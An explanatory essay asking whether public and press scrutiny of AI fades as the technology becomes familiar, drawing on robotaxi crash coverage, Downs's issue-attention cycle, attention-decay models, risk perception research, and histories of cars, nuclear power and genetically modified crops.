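# Does scrutiny of AI fade as the technology becomes familiar, and which risks does it settle on?

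## What does it mean to say that scrutiny follows novelty?

People tend to watch a technology most closely while it is new. Journalists report its first failures at length, legislators hold hearings, and outsiders test the product. People usually expect this interest to fade as the technology becomes ordinary. Social scientists have described a similar rise and fall since at least the early 1970s, mostly for social problems such as pollution and poverty. AI systems are quickly becoming everyday tools, so if scrutiny depends on novelty, it may fade just as they come into wide use.

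Self-driving cars illustrate the worry. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road on foot and pushing her bicycle. Her death made news around the world. In May, Fortune (2018) reported the first findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and that the software had classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Twenty months after the crash, the press was still covering it. Fortune (2019) reported the board's release of more than 400 pages of reports and documents, and Streetsblog's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) called the case the country's first death involving an autonomous car.

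Most later collisions received far less attention. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and ran into a driverless taxi operated by Waymo. The crash left a woman in critical condition and was covered by local television, including in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In August a man died in Dallas after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. CBS News covered the death on its Texas pages in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Other cases appear mainly in regulatory filings. A cyclist in Miami Beach was seriously injured in July, and the account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* is Waymo's own filing to the federal road-safety regulator. The Machine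 Record has a similar entry for an October collision in Atlanta that sent a Waymo passenger to hospital.

These examples don't measure how much coverage there was, and they differ from the Tempe crash in more than date. In Tempe, the autonomous car ran a woman down. In all four 2026 cases, according to the available accounts, another driver triggered the collision, and in Miami Beach and Atlanta the Waymo was standing still. An editor would have had reason to give these crashes less space even in 2018. But in three of the four cases, the account of who did what comes from Waymo, whereas in 2018 it came from federal investigators.

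The phrase "scrutiny follows novelty" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The decay claim is that scrutiny of a technology falls as people become familiar with it. The consequence claim is that oversight weakens as scrutiny falls. The lock-in claim is that early attention fixes on lesser harms, and that laws, budgets and official categories keep reflecting those concerns after the balance of risks has changed.

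The consequence claim could be false even if decay is real. Waymo, for example, had to report the Atlanta collision under a standing federal order, whether or not any reporter cared about it. Decay is also hard to reconcile with lock-in, because decay means that attention fades and lock-in means that it stays where it first settled. Both can be true only if the public moves on but leaves behind rules written for its old worries. A risk's share of attention can also fall while the volume of attention it gets rises. If reports about one AI harm double while reports about all AI harms quadruple, that harm gets more coverage than before but half its previous share.

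### Terms

Attention is how much news coverage, search interest or public concern a subject receives. Scrutiny is attention aimed at finding faults, through critical reporting, investigation or testing by outsiders. An admiring profile of a robotaxi company counts as attention but not as scrutiny. Oversight is the power and practice of checking and correcting a technology's makers and users, and it belongs to regulators, courts and auditors. Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat a technology, or a harm it causes, as ordinary.

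Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues, which is different from how much they care about it. A contributor to the National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) credits Robert Cameron Mitchell, who studied public attitudes to the environment, with distinguishing salience, meaning immediate personal interest, from strength of concern. According to an article in *Resources*, a magazine on environmental policy, the environment largely lost its prominence in the American media after 1972, and by 1977 Americans asked to name the country's biggest problem rarely mentioned it, citing the cost of living and unemployment instead. But when pollsters asked directly about pollution, they found strong and even rising concern. Media coverage alone would therefore have been a poor measure of how much Americans cared.

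### Which harms count as lesser?

The lock-in claim depends on calling some harms lesser, and people disagree about which ones are. Some give priority to harms that have already happened to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest or a refused benefit, and distrust rankings based on events nobody has observed. Others rank harms by the worst possible outcome. They think a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe can outweigh a great many ordinary injuries, and that a society that waits for victims before acting may act too late.

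The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes in its 2026 guidance on responsible AI between an AI incident, in which a system has led to harm, and an AI hazard, in which it plausibly could. People who rank risks by present victims mostly count incidents, while those who focus on the worst case mostly consider hazards. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance is deliberately "risk-agnostic", meaning that it does not rank AI risks for companies. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, regretted that the text did not identify AI's human and environmental risks. The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) made a similar objection in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*.

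Severity can be measured by the damage done per event, the number of people affected, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Companies use similar criteria in human-rights reviews. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a shop may mislead thousands of people, but it does each of them little harm, and a phone call can correct the error. A false facial-recognition match that sends a man to jail does grave damage to one person, and his release undoes only part of it. Fake sexual images of real people are severe by all three criteria, since each victim may suffer badly, there can be many victims, and nobody can reliably remove a picture once it has spread. This is a reason to hesitate before classing such images as minor harms just because they are not catastrophes.

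The three-part measure covers how severe a harm is, but not how likely it is. Definitions of risk often include both, as the EU's AI Act does. The measure therefore cannot be used on its own to decide how much weight an unlikely disaster deserves against a common injury. It also has no formula for adding up its parts. Calling one harm "lesser" is a fair description if it is smaller on every part, but it is a judgement that someone has to defend if the harm is smaller on some parts and larger on others.

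### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public interest fades is Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs, an American economist, argued that the public's sense of crisis tracks changes in real conditions less than it tracks a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. The cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts, but most people have not noticed it. Conditions are usually far worse now than when public interest arrives. Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.
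2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. The public is frightened, and also confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would ask sacrifices of large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Cars cause smog and congestion, and millions of people want cars.
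4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and some get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage, with the advantage of being newer.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue lives on in a kind of limbo, with less attention and occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some problems go this way. These generally share three features to some degree. First, the people who suffer from the problem are a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of it. Second, the suffering results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. For example, interest in the causes of riots fell sharply once riots no longer filled the nightly news.

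Collisions involving driverless taxis fit this description fairly well. They injure few people, the service is useful to many more, and the fiftieth collision is less interesting to television viewers than the first. An AI failure that hurt most of the population at once would lack the first feature, so on Downs's reasoning it should hold attention longer, but that attention would come after the damage.

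Downs was less pessimistic about what follows the peak of public interest than his reputation suggests. While interest is high, governments create agencies and programmes, and these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after interest fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the War on Poverty of the 1960s and was still operating when he wrote, though with far less money than its task required. He also held that problems that have been through the cycle receive more attention and effort on average than problems the public has yet to discover. If he was right on both points, the decay of public interest is not enough to establish the consequence claim.

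Downs's 1972 account of the cycle was informed but untested. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out that he had relied on his own perception and had not measured how prominent issues were. They also noted that he wavered between saying the cycle governs "most key domestic problems" and saying that not all major problems follow it. They went on to test the cycle against changes in US federal bodies. A gap that matters more for AI is that Downs left it unclear whether governments act before or after the public learns what a solution costs. If a law passes first, the agency it creates will already exist when enthusiasm fades, but if the public learns the cost first, the agency may never be created.

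Downs was also describing social problems, which change slowly compared with public interest in them, while a technology can change as fast as news coverage does. In his first stage, conditions are at their worst before anyone notices. With a new technology, it is quite possible that they get worse afterward, because exposure (how much a system is used, and so how many chances it has to do harm) keeps growing after the first alarm has passed. Uber's car in 2018 was a test vehicle, but by 2026 Waymo's cars were driving in Los Angeles, Dallas, Miami Beach and Atlanta. Total harm could rise while interest falls, even if each mile became safer.

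The product changes too. A system may keep its name while gaining abilities that nobody has examined, or a striking new release may revive interest in an old subject and start the cycle again. A later model, in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988), treats public attention as a scarce resource. The media and other public arenas can carry only so many problems at once, and the competition for space, along with the need for sustained drama, produces "successive waves of problem definitions". On that view, attention to a technology may peak more than once. It might be seen as a safety problem one year and an employment problem the next, with different people pressing each case.

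Downs described people growing tired of a problem, whereas the decay claim is about people getting used to a technology. One can happen without the other. Someone can be tired of stories about driverless cars without ever having ridden in one, and a daily passenger can become alarmed after a near miss. Evidence that people have lost interest in an issue therefore does not by itself show that familiarity was the cause.

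### Why attention falls

Attention to an AI risk can fall because engineers or regulators reduced the risk, because people learned that it was small to begin with, or because they grew bored while the danger stayed the same. Only the last is a failure, and a chart of news stories looks the same in all three cases.

In Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out which of these explanations fit seven environmental fears from his childhood. He began with Google searches, where interest in "rainforests" had dropped to about 18 per cent of its 2004 level and "endangered species" to 25 per cent. (Google's index tracks a term's share of all searches, so the number of searches may have fallen much less.) He judged that environmental laws had largely solved air and water pollution in the United States. He considered the fear that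 rubbish would bury the country alarmist, and traced much of it to television coverage of one barge that had nowhere to unload. Rainforest loss was still going on, somewhat more slowly in the Amazon, but people had stopped talking about it. He thought acid rain had been partly solved, partly exaggerated and partly forgotten.

Alexander split the mixed cases into fractions and scored 2⅓ problems as solved, 2⅚ as alarmism and 1⅚ as continuing. By that count, the loss of attention was a failure in about a quarter of cases. He rightly made fun of the arithmetic himself, since these are one essayist's verdicts on a handful of issues that he picked because they had faded. Still, they show that a drop in attention is, by itself, weak evidence of neglect.

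His essay also makes the explanations harder to tell apart. A few writers argued against the landfill scare, but most of the people who stopped worrying had never heard of them. The public may have got bored and happened to be right, in which case it will drop true alarms the same way. And if a risk is low because inspectors keep it low, people who conclude that it has gone away may stop paying for the inspectors.

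Public silence may have another innocent explanation. A later article in Resources argues that once a society agrees on a goal, people tend to leave the means to their elected representatives. Most Americans wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up but didn't know about the arguments over the law that paid for the cleanup. Such delegation is sensible if representatives keep working without public pressure, but according to the consequence claim, they don't.

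Telling these cases apart requires a measure of harm that doesn't come from the news. For driverless taxis, that would be injuries per mile, together with total miles driven. If injuries per mile fell along with interest, the public may have relaxed for good reason. If the rate held steady as the fleet grew, more people were being hurt even though interest had fallen.

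## Why would attention fall as a technology becomes familiar?

If figures for driverless taxis showed that public interest had fallen while the number of people hurt had not, the reason would still be unclear. Editors may have run out of new angles, readers may have grown bored, or passengers may have stopped being afraid. News of a war or an election may have displaced the coverage, or researchers may have moved on to a newer technology. Some of these explanations depend on familiarity and others have little to do with it, and they lead to different predictions about when attention falls and whether it comes back.

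### Newsrooms

Unexpectedness is one of the most important news values, the qualities that make an event worth reporting. Repetition therefore makes an event less newsworthy, even if it does just as much harm. The first lawyer to file court papers citing cases invented by a chatbot was newsworthy for that alone, but the hundredth needs something extra, such as a famous firm, a huge fine or a judge who made the same mistake. If editors choose stories this way, coverage per case should fall as similar cases accumulate, and the cases that still get reported should be increasingly unusual.

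In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said that journalists seldom go back to ask whether a product worked or whether people adopted it, because by the time anyone could answer, "we've often moved on to the next new thing". She also blamed financial pressure, which makes it hard for newsrooms to pay for slow reporting. In 2023, Felix Simon, who studies journalism and AI, described the coverage as a hype cycle that begins with wild promises, followed by stories that are either utopian or dystopian. In his account, more nuanced work comes only after some months, when the cycle begins to cool and interest is falling.

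These are the impressions of people who know the trade, and the article includes no count of stories. If they are right, they complicate the claim that attention falls as AI becomes familiar. AI companies keep releasing products, so there is always something new to cover, but last year's product loses its novelty even though far more people may now be using it. Attention to AI could therefore stay high for years while any particular system gets little scrutiny. Simon told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious checking.

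A newspaper can keep mentioning a subject regularly after it has stopped treating it as a problem to be fixed, and counting articles would miss that change. *Situation or Social Problem*, an analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, found that they varied in how far they presented homelessness as a problem at all.

### Audiences

Boredom among readers is easier to measure than editors' judgement, at least online. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied Digg, a website where users submitted links to news stories and voted for the ones they liked. They assumed that two forces were at work. The more people know a story, the more people there are to pass it on, but as the story ages, each of them becomes less likely to do so. Their model combines the two:

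N_t = (1 + r_t X_t) N_{t−1}

Here N_t is the number of people the story has reached after t minutes, measured by its votes. X_t is a random positive number, the proportion by which the audience would grow in that minute if the story were still fresh. The novelty factor r_t starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. For example, if a story has reached 1,000 people and X_t is 10 per cent, it gains 100 more people in that minute when r_t is 1. With the same audience and X_t, it gains only three when r_t has dropped to 0.03.

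Wu and Huberman estimated the novelty factor from 1,110 stories that they tracked minute by minute. It fell below 0.03 within about three hours, roughly following the curve e^(−0.4t^0.4), which drops steeply and then flattens out. From the curve they calculated a half-life of 69 minutes, the time by which the factor, added up minute by minute, reaches half of its total over the story's whole life. By then the factor itself is far below half its starting value.

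The 69 minutes may not measure boredom. A story usually stayed on Digg's front page for one to two hours, as Wu and Huberman pointed out, so readers may have stopped voting for it because they no longer saw it. Hodas and Lerman (2013), in *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World*, tried to separate the two explanations. They looked at Twitter users who had received a particular link exactly once, and checked whether these users were less likely to pass on older links. Among links between one and ten days old, age made little difference. They concluded that people favour recent material mainly because it is the easiest to find. Their evidence from Digg was less clear because it covered only a story's first 24 hours. On Twitter, some boredom may have set in before the first day was over.

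*Collective Attention and the Dynamics of Group Deals* (2011), summarising research on Twitter, Digg and YouTube, reports that novelty decays along a curve of the same form on each site but at different speeds. So the half-life for one website in 2007 is not a general constant of human attention. If Hodas and Lerman are right, some of what looks like public boredom is caused by decisions about what goes at the top of the page.

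A bigger difficulty is that the model describes single stories. A technology keeps producing new stories, and the model starts each one with a novelty factor of 1. Interest in driverless cars as a whole would fade only if there were fewer stories or if each new one started out less novel than the last. The second is plausible, but the equation has no term for it, and data on individual stories can't establish it.

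### Dread and unfamiliarity

People may also pay less attention because they have become less afraid. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research in which people rated hazards on many qualities. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or fatal, or when its risks and benefits fall on different people. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. People's desire for strict regulation was much more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity.

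Experience with a technology should reduce only its unfamiliarity. A nervous passenger may relax after a dozen rides in a driverless taxi, since most of the fear came from the empty driver's seat. But using a chatbot to write emails every day is no evidence that a terrorist couldn't use one to help make a weapon. Under Slovic's scheme, concern should therefore fall most for risks that alarmed people by being strange, and least for those that could kill many people at once. If attention follows the same pattern, this would weaken the lock-in claim, because familiarity would reduce concern about the smaller risks first.

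A little direct evidence about AI comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). Those who already knew the subject well did not arrive with significantly lower estimates of the risk than those who knew little about it. The event raised the average estimate by 6 percentage points, but it had less effect on people who were already familiar with the subject. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent revised their estimate upwards, compared with 39 per cent of those with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent of those with high familiarity.

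The groups were small (the least familiar of those three had 15 people), and people who go to an evening about human extinction are not typical. They were also familiar with an argument about AI, which is different from being used to the technology. Someone could use a chatbot every day without ever coming across the argument.

Familiarity doesn't explain every case of public calm either. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) lists several serious, well-documented hazards that drew little public interest. Smoking and driving without a seat belt fit the familiarity explanation because they are everyday habits. But the list also includes indoor radon, an invisible radioactive gas that ought to seem unfamiliar.

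### Limited space

A subject can lose attention because something else takes its place, even if no one has tired of it or stopped fearing it. Hilgartner and Bosk described public attention as a scarce resource and gave each public arena a "carrying capacity", so when one problem gains attention, one or more others must lose it. A newspaper has a limited number of prominent pages, and a parliament has a limited number of hours. Members of the public have limited time, money and "surplus compassion" for causes beyond their immediate concerns.

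Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned this account into a simple mathematical model. Each subject holds a share of total attention, π. At every step the model repeats the last change in that share, multiplied by a number α that stands for the appetite for trending topics, and adds random noise ε to represent everything else:

p_{t+1} = π_t + α(π_t − π_{t−1}) + ε_t

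A subject whose result is negative drops out, and a new one replaces it. The model divides each result by the total so the shares add up to 1 again. Subjects that are gaining attention therefore gain more, until there is too little left to take from the others. Their growth slows, and the same rule that raised their shares then lowers them. The formula doesn't include a subject's age or how well people know it, yet subjects still rise and fall in waves.

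Castaldo and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes a fixed capacity without testing for one, and it covers only shares of attention, not volume.

Stories on Digg seemed to compete for attention. *An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009) found that a story's popularity depended strongly on how many others appeared at about the same time. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test. It analysed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky, from six months before the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February to six months after. Non-political subjects and most other politics tended to lose share within users' reposts. But attention to the Israel–Palestine conflict rose along with attention to the new one, and many people who had shared little about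 any of these conflicts became active, so the total pool of attention grew rather than staying fixed.

Kalashi and colleagues also cite a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, which found much stronger evidence that threats compete for attention than for worry. People may therefore still fear a risk that disappears from the news during a crisis.

Another objection is that some issues stay in the news for years. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, noted that theories of competition and of natural life cycles, such as Downs's, mostly describe short bursts of coverage and have difficulty explaining these lasting issues. A problem also doesn't have to take its space from another problem. *Situation or Social Problem* found that some articles on homelessness didn't discuss a social problem, and took this as evidence against a zero-sum contest between problems. Coverage of an AI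 scandal can likewise replace celebrity news instead of coverage of another problem.

### Researchers and funders

Scientists' attention can fade too, and this may matter more in the long run, because reporters and regulators depend on them for evidence. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a cycle with four stages. First, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians then take up the cause, which wins them good headlines, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start from scratch, asking first whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later which uses affect which children. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives, public concern moves to it, and the research starts over.

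Orben's main example is radio. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, and around 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one. Radio was already ordinary in 1941, when the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben holds that widespread concern tends to appear as more people start using a technology, and that it usually ends when a successor arrives. If so, attention usually falls when the successor arrives rather than when the technology becomes familiar. The historians she draws on disagree about whether interest in the older technology then collapses or fades slowly.

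Incentives help keep the cycle going. Scientists can expect more funding, press coverage and prestige for studying the latest worry than for continuing to work on the previous one. In Orben's account, the cycle leads to a loss of knowledge. She isn't describing a loss of vigilance, because she doesn't claim that the public was right to be alarmed about radio or comic books. She cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, it has spread so far that controlling it is expensive and slow. Starting research from nothing each time makes that delay longer.

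Her evidence is historical and mostly concerns media and young people, and she assumes that each technology is replaced by a distinct new one. With AI, the successor is often the next version of the same product. Findings about one version of a chatbot may be out of date before anyone publishes them, even though the public sees a single, increasingly familiar technology.

### Why attention might rise instead

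Because surprise draws attention, people lose interest in failures that keep recurring, but a rare failure can shock them more if they trust the technology, since it departs further from what they expect. Kasperson and colleagues noted that the media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks, and airliner crashes still lead the news although flying has been ordinary for decades.

But total coverage of a technology can fall even as each accident gets more attention. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p. If the chance of an accident on a given day falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, each accident becomes three times as surprising, but accidents become a hundred times rarer. If coverage were proportional to surprise, the total would fall by a factor of about 33. This is only an illustration, since newspapers don't follow the formula.

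Surprise also depends on what people think an accident means. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, an event has "signal value" if it suggests that a new risk has appeared or that a known one is worse than people thought. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people believe they understand trains. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor may cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody is in control. Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, yet the accident led to stricter rules and greater public opposition to nuclear power.

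The effects can spread well beyond the company responsible. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption from all producers then fell by more than 25 per cent.

Signal value could also explain the contrast between Tempe and the collisions of 2026. In Tempe, the car's software had changed how it classified Elaine Herzberg, which suggested a fault that might be present in every similar car. In the later cases another driver started the collision, so people learned little about driverless cars from them. On this view, familiarity protects a technology from scrutiny only while its accidents look like ones people understand. A software update can change how a trusted car behaves overnight, and an accident soon afterwards could seem as ominous as one involving a new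 technology.

Kasperson and colleagues proposed this account as a "fledgling" framework and left the testing to others. It could also be made to fit any outcome after the fact, since anyone can say that an event that caused an uproar must have had high signal value. For the framework to be useful, researchers would have to rate an event's signal value before looking at the coverage.

### Telling the explanations apart

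To test whether editors are tired of driverless cars or short of space, a researcher could compare the number of stories about collisions of similar severity in which the car was equally at fault. If editors are tired of the subject, the count should fall from one collision to the next, whatever else is happening. If space is the constraint, it should fall when a war or an election dominates the news and recover afterwards. One of the studies that Kalashi and colleagues review found this pattern for climate change. The subject lost a lot of attention when COVID-19 arrived and then returned towards its earlier level, which boredom alone would not explain.

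Readership figures could show whether the decline began with editors or with readers. It began with editors if they published fewer stories while each story still had as many readers as before, and with readers if they left before editors cut coverage. The comparison would have to hold a story's position on the page constant, for the reason Hodas and Lerman gave.

Testing Slovic's explanation would require surveys with separate questions about how well people understand a risk and how much they dread it. The surveys would need to follow the same people over several years, because those who were never afraid are the most likely to try the technology first. Orben's explanation could be tested by checking when attention starts to fall. If she is right, it should fall when a rival technology arrives, regardless of how long people have used the old one, and the decline should appear in research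 grants as well as in the news.

The hardest test of the claim that scrutiny fades with familiarity would be to compare press coverage of two equally harmful driverless taxi crashes in a city that has had the taxis for ten years. A drunk driver in another car caused one crash, and a software fault that the manufacturer can't explain caused the other. If the press ignored both, familiarity would have dulled scrutiny in general. If only the software fault made headlines, people would have lost interest only in the accidents they thought they understood.

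## Did scrutiny of earlier technologies fade?

No city has had driverless taxis for ten years, so that comparison is not yet possible. But people have lived with ordinary cars for more than a century, and with nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops for decades. Historians and media researchers have studied how the press and the public treated each one. If the decay claim is right, critical attention should have been highest when each technology was new and fallen as people got used to it.

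### Cars

American companies had sold cars since the 1890s, but the angriest campaigns against cars came in the 1920s, after mass ownership had filled the streets with them. The historian Peter Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that many Americans then saw the car and its driver as tyrants who took away other people's freedom. A 1923 editorial in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, quoted in a University of Virginia article, called it "the perjury of a murderer" for a driver to plead unavoidable accident after killing a child who had darted into the road.

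In Cincinnati that year, residents outraged by the number of children killed put a measure on the ballot. Dawid (2012) recounts in *Traffic Fatalities* that it would have required every vehicle in the city to carry a speed governor, a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, supporters bought quarter-page newspaper advertisements, while opponents bought full pages and predicted an enormous loss of business. Voters rejected the measure.

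Car interests acted while the public was still alarmed. According to Norton, Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that bad publicity about casualties could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". His solution was to persuade city people that streets were made for vehicles. According to an article on the history site Bunk, local automobile clubs joined public safety campaigns partly for the same reason, and in cities such as Cincinnati they marked the sites of fatal crashes to warn motorists. Norton's book *Fighting Traffic* also describes campaigns that taught pedestrians to look after themselves. The word "jaywalker", which had meant someone who got in the way of other pedestrians, came to mean someone who got in the way of cars.

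The struggle over streets ended in the mid-1930s, according to a review of Norton's book on the blog Automobile and American Life (2009). Norton wrote, in a passage quoted by the University of Virginia (2006), that most people came to agree "readily or grudgingly" that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Scrutiny did fade in this case, but familiarity was only part of the cause, because the car industry had worked for years to bring that about. The evidence, mostly newspapers, speeches and campaign records, shows that hostility rose and fell but doesn't provide a yearly count.

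Scrutiny came back about thirty years later. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. By September 1966 the United States had a law providing for federal safety standards for new cars. Cars had by then existed for about seventy years, and most American households owned one. Many more people were dying on the roads each year than in 1923, although deaths per mile driven had fallen a great deal.

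So neither novelty nor a rising death rate explains the return, but the target of blame had changed. Campaigners in the 1920s had mostly blamed drivers and speed, and later safety campaigns had added careless pedestrians. Nader blamed the manufacturers, which made an ordinary crash a possible sign of a fault in thousands of other cars.

A familiar technology drew scrutiny again in 2000, when failures of Firestone tyres caused fatal crashes. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, found 463 articles on Firestone tyre safety that year in the New York Times and the Washington Post. The same newspapers ran 373 on broadband internet and 324 on the Human Genome Project, both far newer than the tyre.

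### Nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco

Attitudes to nuclear power went the other way, from enthusiasm to criticism. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they write, the public was just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous.

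They tell similar stories about pesticides and smoking. In 1957 the US government sprayed pesticide from the air over almost the entire South, because officials believed they could eradicate the fire ant. Twenty years later, people associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. Smoking was glamorous in the 1950s, but by the 1980s many Americans thought it unhealthy and dirty.

Baumgartner and Jones followed eight public issues through the twentieth century. They coded entries in the Readers' Guide, an index of American magazines, along with the New York Times and records of Congress, and collected separate data on how serious each problem was. In their account, a wave of enthusiasm for a new technology lets its industry and friendly officials set up institutions that favour it. These arrangements can last for decades, but they break down when the public starts to see the issue differently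 or when opponents get the decision moved to another part of government.

They also found that the media tend to concentrate on one image of an issue at a time. When that image is hopeful, a new technology can get plenty of attention and very little scrutiny. Nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco received most of their scrutiny after they were well established, whereas the claim that scrutiny fades assumes that attention and scrutiny both start high.

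The turn against nuclear power seems to have begun by the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that is usually used to explain it. In *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, Koomey (2013) gives the short answer "no" and summarises an article he wrote with Nate Hultman showing that the American industry faced major challenges before the accident. Three Mile Island probably intensified the change.

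Time alone did not end opposition to nuclear power. In a book described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former board chairman of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared nuclear power with the railways. Opposition to railways soon faded in the nineteenth century, but opposition to nuclear power persisted even though no accident at a Western plant had caused casualties outside the plant. The comparison fits Slovic's distinction between dread and unfamiliarity.

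Public interest in nuclear power eventually fell. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of about fifty years of research on attitudes, concluded that most Americans now think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks. Support and opposition are about equal, and few people hold strong views. Yet when asked, people still tend to think of waste, accidents and radiation, so the loss of interest does not mean the public decided that the fears were foolish.

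Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain how powerful industries can be defeated, so their cases over-represent defeated industries. The cases show that scrutiny can arrive late, but not how often it does.

### Genetically modified crops

The best yearly record is for plant biotechnology. Nisbet and Huge collected all the relevant news and opinion articles they could find in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1978 to 2004, a total of 767. They grouped the articles by stages in US policy, and dividing each stage's total by its number of years shows how coverage changed over time.

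| Period | Articles | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–87 | 86 | 11 |
| 1988–94 | 99 | 14 |
| 1995–97 | 33 | 11 |
| 1998–99 | 139 | 70 |
| 2000–02 | 305 | 102 |
| 2003–04 | 105 | 53 |

Coverage reached a first small peak of 31 articles in 1987, which the averages don't show. By then companies had asked to test modified organisms outdoors, opponents had sued, and some organisms had been released without approval. The Reagan administration had responded in 1986 with a framework that created no new regulation and divided responsibility among three existing agencies. Nisbet and Huge argue that the framework moved decisions into offices where scientists and industry had most of the access, leaving reporters little open conflict to write about.

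Coverage then stayed below twenty articles a year through most of the 1990s. The press was paying least attention while regulators were setting the precedents and the industry was growing fastest. During that time the Food and Drug Administration approved the Flavr Savr tomato and milk from cows treated with a genetically engineered hormone, both without special labelling, and Monsanto's share price rose from $10 to nearly $60.

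The second wave began in 1999, when a letter in *Nature* reported that monarch butterflies had died in a laboratory after eating pollen from modified corn, and protesters took up the issue at the World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle. The wave peaked in 2000 with StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed because of concern about allergies. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist working with a coalition of campaign groups, suspected that StarLink had got into human food. He sent Taco Bell shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them, and then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested. *The Washington Post* published the story on 18 September, and Kraft recalled its taco shells four days later. It later emerged that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination as early as 1997.

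Much of this attention was critical. Nisbet and Huge scored how prominent themes were in each article, from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant). Scientific uncertainty, which included doubts about safety, averaged 1.17 in 1980–87 and 1.05 in 2000–02, the two periods when attention peaked. The average was lowest during Monsanto's rise in the mid-1990s. Scrutiny therefore fell and recovered along with attention.

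By 2000, modified varieties made up 26 per cent of the corn, 68 per cent of the soy and 69 per cent of the cotton planted in the United States. Farmers were used to these crops, but many shoppers had been eating them for years without knowing it, because at least 60 per cent of processed foods contained modified ingredients and the law didn't require labels saying so. To those shoppers, the news about StarLink could seem to be about something new. Widespread use of a technology is a poor guide to how familiar its users are with it, especially when they can't see it.

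The wave of coverage was still modest. The two newspapers together put the subject on the front page only eight times in 2000, and a database count found 155 articles that year, a third of the number on Firestone tyres. StarLink competed for coverage with a disputed presidential election. Polls found that the public remained largely unconcerned.

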